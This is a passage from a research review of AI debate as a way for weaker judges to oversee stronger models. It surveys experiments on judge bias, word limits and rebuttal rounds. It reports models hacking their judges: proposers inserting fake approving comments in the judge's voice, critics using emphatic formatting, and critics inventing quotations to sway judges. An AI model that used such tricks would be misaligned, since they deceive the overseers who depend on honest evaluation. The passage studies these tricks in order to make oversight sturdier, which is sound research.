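Debate no longer had an advantage, because training had removed most of the errors that a consultant could exploit, leaving the critic little to prevent. Judges that saw the claim learned mostly to believe it and to mark it down when the cells contradicted it, which was enough to keep the proposer fairly honest. Including the critic also had a drawback, since it used two of the four cells to attack.

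The shuffled controls suggest that the judges made little use of the contest between the two sides. Knowing who had revealed each cell helped the judge a lot when the claim was hidden but hardly at all when it was visible, perhaps only because this knowledge let the judge work out what the proposer was claiming.

The critic may still be necessary in practice despite this result. The judges learned from the true classes, but real supervisors need debate because they lack the right answers. Irving and colleagues kept their judge fixed for the same reason. A human judge will have errors that nobody knows how to train away, so the frozen judge is more realistic in this respect. With the frozen judge, the critic raised proposer accuracy by between 5 and 23 points over consultancy.

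In most of the debates with trained judges, the two-turn version beat the four-turn version by 4 to 10 points, and the experimenters found no clear explanation. One possible cause is limited search. Checking every play was too slow while the judge kept changing, so the players considered 36 candidate pairs per turn in the two-turn version and six candidate cells per turn in the four-turn version. With the frozen judge and a complete search, the two versions differed by less than half a point in proposer accuracy.

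The post also compares rules for what the critic has to claim. In the results above, the critic only attacks and never has to name a better class, which may leave the judge too doubtful of good claims. But if the critic has to name a class right after the proposer does, and the proposer's class is strong, the critic's best choice is the same class. The two then tie whatever they reveal, so neither has a reason to show useful cells. With this rule, judges that saw only the cells scored about 58% on the digits, no better than with random cells.

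The proposed solution is to let the critic name its class last, after both sides have revealed all their cells. The critic still has to commit to a class, but it cannot make the evidence irrelevant in advance. With this rule and two turns, the judge's accuracy on the digits was 87.8%. The rule made little difference when the judge could see the claims. It appeals mainly for open-ended questions, where forcing the two sides to give different answers would require a reliable test of whether the answers differ in substance.

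Pixels leave out the arguments that debaters normally provide. A judge with unlimited computing power could work out every argument from the evidence alone, so the post suggests that arguments help most when the judge lacks computing power rather than evidence. In a small test, the players could attach a one-bit signal to every cell. They used the signals mostly to repeat the proposer's claim, and accuracy barely changed. The signals totaled only four bits, far less than a conversation carries, so the result is weak evidence about debates in words.

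### Verified quotations from stories

In experiments with text, debaters have evidence as well as arguments. The best-known ones use QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts. Researchers usually pick its science-fiction stories, because a judge cannot know what happens in them. For each question, they keep the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. These experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and tested models far weaker than today's.

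Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates from a university debate team, to act as debaters, consultants and judges. The software highlighted verified quotations, so the judge knew that those words appeared in the story. Debaters could reveal much of a story if a debate went on long enough, which would have removed the information asymmetry. To discourage this, the judge's score was

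S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. For a judge at 80% on the right answer, an extra round was worth its cost only if it raised that figure to about 83%. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% scored −1.

Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. The average score was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy, so the average judge in a consultancy would have scored better by ignoring the consultant. The difference in accuracy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy partway through the project, by which time the group of participants had changed.

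They also measured how much the judge learned, using the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the judge's final to initial probability on the right answer. Moving from 50% to 95% gains 0.93 bits, while moving from 50% to 5% loses 3.3, so a few confident mistakes can cancel many successes. Human debate conveyed an average of 0.09 bits per round, and human consultancy 0.01.

Judges saw more of the story in consultancy than in debate, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5%, so the amount of text shown does not explain why consultancy did worse. Consultants quoted more per round than the two debaters together, 402 characters against 362, and their sessions lasted longer. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it, so debaters need less direct evidence. The choice of evidence mattered too. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong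 verdict, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal key evidence that an opponent would have had every reason to quote.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts as debaters, debate had no advantage. Together, the model debaters quoted only 127 of a possible 500 characters per round, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations.

Khan and colleagues got better debates from a later version of GPT-4, partly by generating 16 versions of each speech and keeping the best (best-of-N sampling). Their software compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marked it as verified or unverified. They note that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer is right.

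| Experts and judge | Judge without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People as experts, people judging (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 as expert, people judging (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo as expert, people judging (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo as expert, a model judging (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

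The human results come from 21 judges and 47 questions, and letting the judges ask their own questions did not improve the results. A model judge that could read the full story scored 92.5%, so debate closed around 60% of the gap between that score and the score of a model judge without help.

More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts in this study, and accuracy dropped when the researchers also tried weaker debaters with human judges. Part of the stronger debaters' skill was in handling evidence. They used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters more often made quotations up. When human judges reached a wrong verdict in a debate, the most common cause was the honest debater's poor choice of quotations, which was present in 67% of cases.

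Khan and colleagues also tested the quotations and arguments separately. On these questions, model judges did best when they saw only quotations from the story, less well when they saw both, and worst when they saw only arguments. Unverified arguments gave the dishonest debater a chance to explain away the evidence. The researchers kept the arguments because people find debates that include them more natural to read.

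### When the judge has the same material

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether these gains depended on hiding the text. They used nine sets of questions. In three, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. Five covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge without an article, so the judge and the debaters had the same material and differed only in ability. The ninth combined text with images that everyone could see. In the main experiments, the debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the four judges ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

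When judges could not see the article, they did better with debate than with consultancy or on their own, except for Gemma 7B, which did no better with debate than on its own. But all four judges did better still when they received the full article instead of the parts that two stronger models had selected.

On the questions without an article, debate still beat consultancy, but its advantage over the judge's own answer was small or absent:

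| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, no hidden article |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two mid-strength judges the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. On the questions with images, debate did not significantly change judges' accuracy compared with answering alone. Debater strength mattered less on questions without a hidden article, where judge accuracy hardly changed from one debater to another. In a separate test, having debaters take turns instead of speaking simultaneously made no significant difference.

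The researchers read 12 logic debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's reasoning, but the judge did not use the point. An objection to a proof helps only a judge who can follow it, unlike a quotation from a story, which can settle a question about the story almost by itself.

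Khan and colleagues had seen similar results in earlier tests. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten standard question sets, it did worse than a single model on all but one, a test of common misconceptions. Claude 2, a weaker judge, did not benefit from GPT-4's debates either. A judge with the same material as the debaters can ignore the transcript and rely on its own knowledge. The researchers suspected that weaker models were also poor at weighing arguments.

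Forcing one debater to defend a wrong answer causes more trouble in mathematics than with long stories, because it is hard to build a convincing case for a false result. Khan and colleagues found that models trained to be honest often conceded, in which case a judge could score 100% without checking anything. Long stories avoid this because they contain enough ambiguous passages to support a tempting wrong answer. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) uses questions about images and holds a debate only when two models that can see the image already disagree. Each defends its own answer, and a less expert language model judges.

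### Retrieval or oversight

Critics argue that the hidden-text experiments show that models can retrieve evidence, not that debate can supervise a model that reasons better than its judge. Kenton and colleagues argue this because the quotations seemed to contribute more to judge accuracy than the arguments did, and additional rounds did not help. The judge may therefore have gained little from hearing the debaters point out each other's flaws. They also doubt that a human supervising a superhuman system would have anything as dependable as a tool for checking quotations. Carro and colleagues restate the wider point that debaters should have an advantage over the judge in several abilities, such as reasoning, creativity and knowledge, not only in access to a text.

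The usual defence of hiding the text is that it makes the judge depend on the debate. According to *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), the judge then has to decide purely on the quality of the arguments, which makes the result more sensitive to reasoning skill. Khan and colleagues add that the strongest available model can serve as judge without being able to answer alone. Both are good reasons to use the design for comparing debaters, but they do not answer the objection, because Khan and colleagues found in the same study that model judges did better with no arguments at all.

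Irving and colleagues described the design as a stand-in from the start. In 2018 no system was more capable than people at most tasks, so they used a gap in knowledge between debater and judge in place of a gap in ability. That reason is much weaker now that researchers can pair strong and weak models on tasks where their abilities differ.

A better defence is that some real questions involve more material than any judge can read. Irving and colleagues mention a ten-gigapixel image of the sky and a question about the whole internet. Answering such questions depends largely on finding the decisive passage, so an opponent who gains by quoting what the other side left out is useful even if nobody reasons especially well. The stories in QuALITY are too short to test this properly. They are around 7,000 tokens (word fragments) long, so a model can read them in full, and Kenton and colleagues showed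 that doing so works better. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for a much larger body of evidence, such as the scientific literature, or for things a model knows but cannot cite.

Retrieval does not explain the whole effect either. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges reached better verdicts with human debaters than with consultants, even though the debaters showed them less of the story. In the experiment by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, debate did somewhat better than double consultancy, which delivers evidence from both sides without refutation.

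How much worse consultancy looks depends partly on the judge. Julian Michael said in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the model judge Khan and colleagues used believed the consultant about 90% of the time. With a judge that trusting, adding almost any opponent would appear to help. In the later work with Arnesen, which also used hidden stories, the researchers trained a better-calibrated judge, and debate was still the only protocol in which stronger debaters led to significantly more accurate verdicts.

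A test of the judge's checking alone requires tasks that hide nothing from the judge. Elasky and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to evidence from the hidden passage, so they chose problems that a judge could in principle solve from what is on the page. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that debate improved the judge's verdicts on code and logic tasks under some conditions.

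## Limits on the length of each speech

Most protocols limit how much debaters can write, usually with a maximum number of words per speech. A low limit gives the judge less to read and leaves little room for padding, but it may also leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

### Attention and explanation

People lose concentration over long transcripts, so Carro and colleagues told their debaters to stay within 100 words per turn. Weak models have trouble with length too. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues put six worked examples in the judge's prompt. Their weakest judge, Gemma 7B, then failed to answer in debates on three of the nine question sets, and some of its replies made no sense. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the text had become too long for it. Current models can read far more than this, so their judging depends on how carefully they use what they read.

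Elasky and colleagues scored judges' written reasoning to see whether each judge had checked the solution itself or only summarised what the debaters said. The two weaker judges checked less often when the debate was cut to its opening statements, so a short transcript does not guarantee a careful reading. Among its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution in 82% of cases after hearing only the proposer, 31% after a full debate and 16% after opening statements alone. For a small Qwen model, the figures were 67%, 53% and 25%. The three stronger judges checked in at least 91% of cases in both kinds of debate.

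An equal length limit for both sides can favour the side that is wrong, because it may take a whole paragraph to correct a mistake made in one sentence. In theory, an objection in cross-examination can be very short, since the critic only has to name one wrong step. But real solutions leave steps out, and some mistakes are not confined to one step. If the proposer has misread the question, for example, every later line may follow correctly from the wrong reading, and the critic has to set out both readings and show that the difference changes the answer.

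### Length bias in model judges

A judge has a length bias, or verbosity bias, if it favours longer answers because they are longer. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured this bias with 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge would have called a tie. The score is

b = P(judge picks the longer answer) − P(judge picks the shorter answer)

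A judge that picks the longer answer in 60% of pairs and the shorter one in 20%, with ties in the rest, scores +0.40. Soumik also compared plain prose with the same content formatted in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold type. In the table, a positive score means the judge favoured the longer or the formatted version.

| Judge | Length | Markdown formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
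| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Length bias is common in these models but not universal. With only 50 pairs, the two small negative scores may be due to chance. In 25 more pairs, where the shorter answer had been cut off, every judge picked the longer, complete answer at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 could apparently tell content from padding, while the other three overrated the padding. Every judge except Llama was more biased towards formatting than towards length. Two human annotators showed much less preference for formatting, choosing the markdown version 57% of the time on average in a sample of 30 pairs, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the five judges.

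Longer answers usually contain more information as well, so the two preferences are hard to separate. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of models that judge answers about images, measures them separately. It defines length bias as a difference in accuracy:

LB = accuracy when the right answer is longer − accuracy when the right answer is shorter

In the original data, the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of cases, and judges were more than 65% accurate. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. A judge may therefore seem reliable only because detailed answers are usually correct. Training can remove this correlation, because a debater that wins by adding detail will learn to add it whether or not its answer is correct.

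There is less evidence about people, and the experiment by Liu and colleagues on cognitive biases was too small to isolate the effect of length.

### Training with a limit on the critic

The most direct evidence on speech limits comes from a training study that Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, using the same model to write solutions as the proposer and argue against them as the critic. The judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the held-out validation problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

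The judge read the question, the solution and the critique, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The proposer's reward r was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received 1 − r. In these runs the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

The word limit applied to what the critic wrote for the judge. Both players could reason privately at any length, and the proposer's solution had no limit. The critic's prompt stated a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and the training algorithm subtracted a penalty in proportion to any excess. For a critique of w words under a limit of L, the critic's reward was

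R = 1 − r − λ × max(0, w − L)

where λ is the penalty for each extra word. The paper does not give its value. If λ were 0.01, writing 30 words too many would cost 0.3, which would pay off only if the extra words won over at least three of the eight votes. The rule puts a price on extra words instead of forbidding them.

Kenton and colleagues added the limit after preliminary runs without one failed. The critic's speeches grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem. In a blog post about the study, the researchers add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. A proposer that loses no matter what it writes gets no useful signal about which solutions are right.

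Kenton and colleagues blame the judge's verbosity bias. This is plausible because Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both showed such a bias in Soumik's test, though it did not include Flash Lite. But they give no figures for the runs without a limit, and their blog post notes that the critic also has the advantage of seeing the solution first and adapting its attack. Longer critiques may also have won because they had room for more objections, rather than because the judge favored length itself. The preliminary runs cannot separate these explanations.

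Models may learn such tricks easily in training because the tricks work on any question. When the researchers cut the training data to a fifth, reward on new problems fell noticeably for the model that learned from correct answers, but much less for the one that learned from the judge's verdicts. The researchers suggest that a weakness in the judge carries over from one problem to the next more readily than mathematical skill does.

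With the word limit in place, the judge stayed reliable for longer and accuracy on the validation problems peaked higher:

| Source of the reward | Peak proposer accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge, with a word-limited critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The share of the gap that debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

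The gain of about two points is modest. It comes from three runs without a critic and four with one, and the run on correct answers was not repeated. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic. Without one it declined, and a developer who lacked the correct answers would not know when to stop training before accuracy fell.

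In the transcripts, the proposer trained without a critic learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic, approving its own solution. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Training with a critic kept the proposer from learning to insert these comments, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

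Two further tests support the main result. Kenton and colleagues prompted the proposer to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and accuracy reached about the same peak as before. They also matched proposers and critics from different stages of training against each other under the 100-word limit. Both roles improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which debaters forget how to catch lies. Training was slower, however, partly because half of each batch went to practising critiques.

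### What fits into 150 words

The runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar accuracy and training curves. Each limit had only one run, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. The study tested no limit above 150 words, so it does not show how much further a developer could raise the limit before the critic dominated the debate.

A short critique can expose a fairly technical mistake. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the proposer was asked for the smallest possible value of a product and answered about 15.86, assuming that a sum could be as low as 3.62. The critic explained in about 70 words that, at this value, an equation has only one real solution, while the problem requires three. The judge checked the point and rejected the answer. The correct answer was about 15.97.

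A false objection fits into a short speech as easily as a true one. In another debate the solution was correct, but the critic again claimed there was a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from its instructions. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection. Because the two critiques sounded alike, the judge could tell them apart only by doing the mathematics.

Early in training, the critic often conceded when it found no mistake. Later it rarely conceded, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. It learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which often convinced the judge. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number should be real or complex, which occasionally won some votes but rarely a majority.

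With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language. It occasionally dominated the game, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The blog post describes critiques in which the critic used capital letters and demanded a verdict against a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Kenton and colleagues say this looks like judge hacking. The judge's prompt already included an instruction to ignore persuasive language.

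A word limit doesn't restrict formatting, which Soumik found influences Gemini judges even more than length does. Stripping out bold type and capitals before the judge reads a critique would be a simple remedy, but Kenton and colleagues do not report trying it. A limit doesn't stop bluffing either. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and restricting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. Adding a rebuttal from the proposer partly made up for the weaker judge.

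The researchers acknowledge that the limit can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error in enough depth, even when a longer explanation might help the judge. They worry that the judge will miss subtle flaws as a result, but they do not measure how often this happens.

The word limit may do the most harm when the critic has found a flaw but cannot show that it matters. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a bad step can still reach the right answer. Kenton and colleagues note that the judge may then have to work out the answer itself. A critic with more space could supply a full alternative solution, which would seldom fit into 150 words.

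In a separate experiment, they trained only the critic and rewarded it using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They suggest the judge may have been too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. Longer speeches might have helped, but they did not test this.

Limiting the proposer's text worked badly in the one version the researchers tried. They asked a proposer working without a critic to write its solution in numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that the judge could check one step at a time. Accuracy peaked at a lower level than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. The researchers think the proposer spent effort on the format instead of the mathematics. Because they changed the layout and the length together, the result does not show that a limit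 on the length of the whole solution would fail.

### Limits in other studies

Other researchers have mostly set limits to make a comparison fair or a transcript readable. Khan and colleagues allowed a consultant 300 words per speech, twice a debater's 150, so that both protocols gave the judge up to 900 words over three rounds. Michael and colleagues had doubled the consultant's limits for the same reason. Khan and colleagues also used word limits to reduce their model judges' verbosity bias.

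*Auto-Arena* (2024) describes a system that ranks language models by having them debate each other before a panel of model judges. The system gives both sides the same word limit and tells the judges to choose the shorter answer when two are equally good. That instruction works against length bias without restricting what debaters can say, but judges may not follow it. The paper reports basing its word limits on a study of different lengths. Because the system was designed to rank models fairly, these limits may not be the best ones for finding the truth.

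| Study | Limit per speech | Reason | Did it compare limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | 50, 100 or 150 words, not applied to the solution | To stop the critic from winning by length | Yes, with one run for each |
| Khan and colleagues | 150 words, or 300 for a consultant | Equal reading and less length bias | Not in the main comparisons |
| Carro and colleagues | 100 words | Human readers' attention | No |
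| *Auto-Arena* | 300 words, or 400 for tasks such as writing and coding | Fairness between models | Yes, before the main experiment |

The 100-word limit for human readers is an assumption. Carro and colleagues varied the judges, their prior beliefs and how groups of judges reached a verdict, but they did not test whether people judge better after 100-word speeches than after longer ones. With three turns for each debater, their judges read at most about 600 words, which takes most adults a few minutes, so people might well be able to handle longer speeches.

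Models often exceed a word limit that is only stated in the prompt, so the stated limit is a poor guide to how much the judge read. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), for example, set a maximum of 100 words per argument in the prompt but did not enforce it. Penalizing overlong arguments during training at least gives the debater an incentive to stay within the limit.

Changing how the judge reads might make strict limits less necessary. *Debatrix* (2024) presents a model judge that analyses a debate speech by speech, in order. In tests on 100 debates from the website DebateArt, about half of which were at least 4,000 tokens long, it was the only judge tested whose error stayed fairly low regardless of debate length. But those debaters had not trained against the judge, and a critic that had might still find a way to win by writing more.

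## The number of rebuttal rounds

The shortest debate is a solution and one critique. If the critique is false, a rebuttal round lets the proposer explain why, but it also gives both sides another chance to mislead the judge. With fixed models, most of the gain comes from the first critique. Rebuttals have helped in some but not all experiments that select or train the models to win.

### Early tests with human judges

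Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about QuALITY stories. 194 online workers chose between the answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story and the arguments. They were most accurate when they saw the story and selected quotations without arguments. Each writer had not seen the other side's case, so the researchers suggested that debate might need a round in which the two sides answer each other.

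*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and allowed judges up to five minutes per judgment. With only the story and quotations, judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time in both rounds. When they also saw arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time after the first round and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. None of these differences was statistically significant. The judges could search the story themselves, so they needed the debate less than judges in later experiments where the story was hidden.

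### Fixed models and the first critique

Elasky and colleagues ran the most direct test with fixed models in May 2026. In the full version, the proposer gave a solution, the critic made a first statement, and both then gave two rounds of simultaneous speeches. In the short version, the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first statement. The researchers count all the simultaneous speeches as rebuttals because both sides knew each other's position before the first round.

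The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The debaters were stronger than their judges in all five pairings. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. *When does debate help a weak judge?* later added mathematics problems. The table gives the judges' macro-F1 scores.

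| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
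| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On code and logic, full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings. For the larger Qwen pair, the gain fell to about 7 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In the other two pairings, debate made no significant difference, and Elasky and colleagues estimate they would probably have detected a gain larger than 3 to 5 points. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. Wrong acceptances fell by 7 to 10 points as a share of all verdicts.

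Some of the advantage in mathematics comes from consultancy's poor performance. With gpt-oss, full debate beat consultancy by 6 points but did no better than showing the judge the solution alone. According to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a consultant's extra speeches often persuaded the judge to accept a wrong answer.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference on code and logic. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Rebuttals also roughly doubled the number of tokens used. With Gemini, they raised the cost per puzzle from about $0.13 to $0.49.

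The effect was small partly because most debates contained no dispute. The critic could agree, and did in 68% to 82% of debates, depending on the pairing. When it objected, it was usually right. False objections to correct solutions made up 0.8% to 3.5% of debates in four pairings and 10.7% in the fifth, so there was seldom a false objection for a rebuttal to correct.

The debaters also did not always move closer to the truth when they disagreed. In one programming debate, the critic traced a correct program by hand and left out a step that updates a counter. The proposer pointed out the omission, but the critic repeated the same faulty trace. In a logic debate, the critic made a good objection and later abandoned it, and the judge caught the wrong answer only because it went back to that objection.

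### What a judge needs to gain from a critique

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold:

- The critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
- The judge checks what the critic says instead of merely summarising it.

They measured the first condition by comparing the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge who saw only the solution. The critic clearly led in the three pairings where debate helped. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pair led by only 0.7 points. Every debater in the study was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to help.

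For the second condition, a language model scored sampled transcripts for how often each judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Judge | No critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

Two of the programming debates show the difference. In one, the task was to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The critic said that the program allowed totals that were too small. The Qwen3.5-35B judge then worked out its own case with three nodes, where the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and saw that the program was wrong to accept less. In the other, a gpt-oss critic used its final rebuttal to give a decisive counterexample, an input of 0, for which the program printed 4 instead of 1. The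 judge wrongly claimed that the code had a special rule for 0 and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker than the table suggests, because it leaves out wrong verdicts and no person checked the reviewing model's labels. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it gets right, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder, which explains some of the drop. But the researchers suspect that much of debate's benefit comes from judges deferring without scrutiny to a critic that knows more than they do. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so the study can't show whether both are necessary.

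A further test supports the first condition. The researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger model that had written the speeches and kept the same transcripts. The judge's score rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 in debate. Debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to about 3 because the stronger judge could find most errors without help.

Julian Michael objected in a comment that this was not really adversarial debate. The critic may agree, and both sides can win together, which makes the critic more like an assistant to the grader. He also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, because judges agree with the speaker more often in consultancy. *When does debate help a weak judge?* addresses this second concern by reporting plain accuracy, which also rose by 8 to 11 points in the three pairings on code and logic. The first objection still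 limits what the study can show about rebuttals, because an opponent who can win only by objecting would object to correct solutions too, giving the proposer something to rebut.

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested more rounds in a system that evaluates the safety of language models, keeping the system's models fixed. It measured agreement between judgments with κ, which corrects for chance.

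| Rounds of debate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.722 |

The first round produced about three quarters of the total gain. The next two rounds added a little, and the paper attributes the slight fall after the third to noise and accumulating errors. With fixed models, more than one round can therefore help, but the added benefit soon becomes small.

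### Selecting speeches that win

Fixed models do not learn from losing, so Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N sampling to approximate the effect of such learning. For each question, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500. The judge answered "yes" or "no" to whether a solution was right, and the solution's score was the probability the judge gave to "yes".

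If N solutions are ranked by score from 1 (lowest) to N (highest), the chance that best-of-n keeps the solution with rank r is

P(r) = (r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

The critic's ranking runs the other way because it wants a low score. The calculation starts with the last speech and works backwards. With very strong selection, the value of a solution s is

V(s) = min over c, max over b, of J(s, c, b)

where c is a critique, b is a rebuttal and J is the judge's score after reading all three. The proposer then chooses the solution with the highest value. Since n can differ for each role, the researchers could select hard among solutions while using ordinary, unselected critiques.

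The main results come from 28 questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and a smaller Qwen model as the judge. The questions included programming problems from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The group picked questions that Sonnet solved in more than 5% and at most 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement.

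On the programming problems, adding a critique countered the judge hacking that occurred without a critic and raised accuracy. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the visual puzzles. On the Lean proofs, a critique reduced judge hacking, but the rebuttal lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate.

Arcadia Alignment does not explain the result on Lean. The judge had to read a proof and decide whether it would pass the checker, often without knowing whether the software library contained a lemma in the form the proposer used. The rebuttal prompt instructed the proposer to state the lemma's real name and form and never to concede. A judge with no access to the library may believe a confident answer, in which case the rebuttal adds persuasion but nothing the judge can check.

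Longer debates also use more computation, which alone might explain the gains. The group tested this by giving a proposer with no opponent as many thinking tokens as the longest transcript contained. The extra thinking improved accuracy, but it did worse than debate on the programming problems and visual puzzles and better on the Lean proofs.

Critiques and rebuttals helped, but selecting the strongest ones added almost no further benefit. One programming example shows why selection might help and what can go wrong. The proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases, said the formula happened to match them, and insisted that it must fail somewhere. The judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being right.

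A stronger critique used a network with a centre and two outer points. The formula gives an average of 6 steps, the critic calculated 4, and the judge's score fell to zero. The true average is 5, because the first step reaches one outer point and getting from there to the other takes 4 more on average. The critic was right that the formula fails but miscalculated the average, and the judge, which answers in one word, had no room to check the calculation. On another problem, even the best critiques failed to produce a counterexample, and selecting among them reduced accuracy.

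A follow-up analysis posted in the comments compares two uses of extra critiques. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging critique had very little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. This suggests that much of the benefit came from less noisy scores rather than from stronger critiques.

These results are preliminary. A sample of 28 questions, only ten of them from LiveCodeBench, is too small to detect modest gains from a stronger critic. A second set of 30 questions, chosen at random from those that Sonnet solved sometimes but not always, showed the same general pattern. The debaters also had no private reasoning. Critics often raised several flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. The researchers suspect that the judge had stopped trusting them by then.

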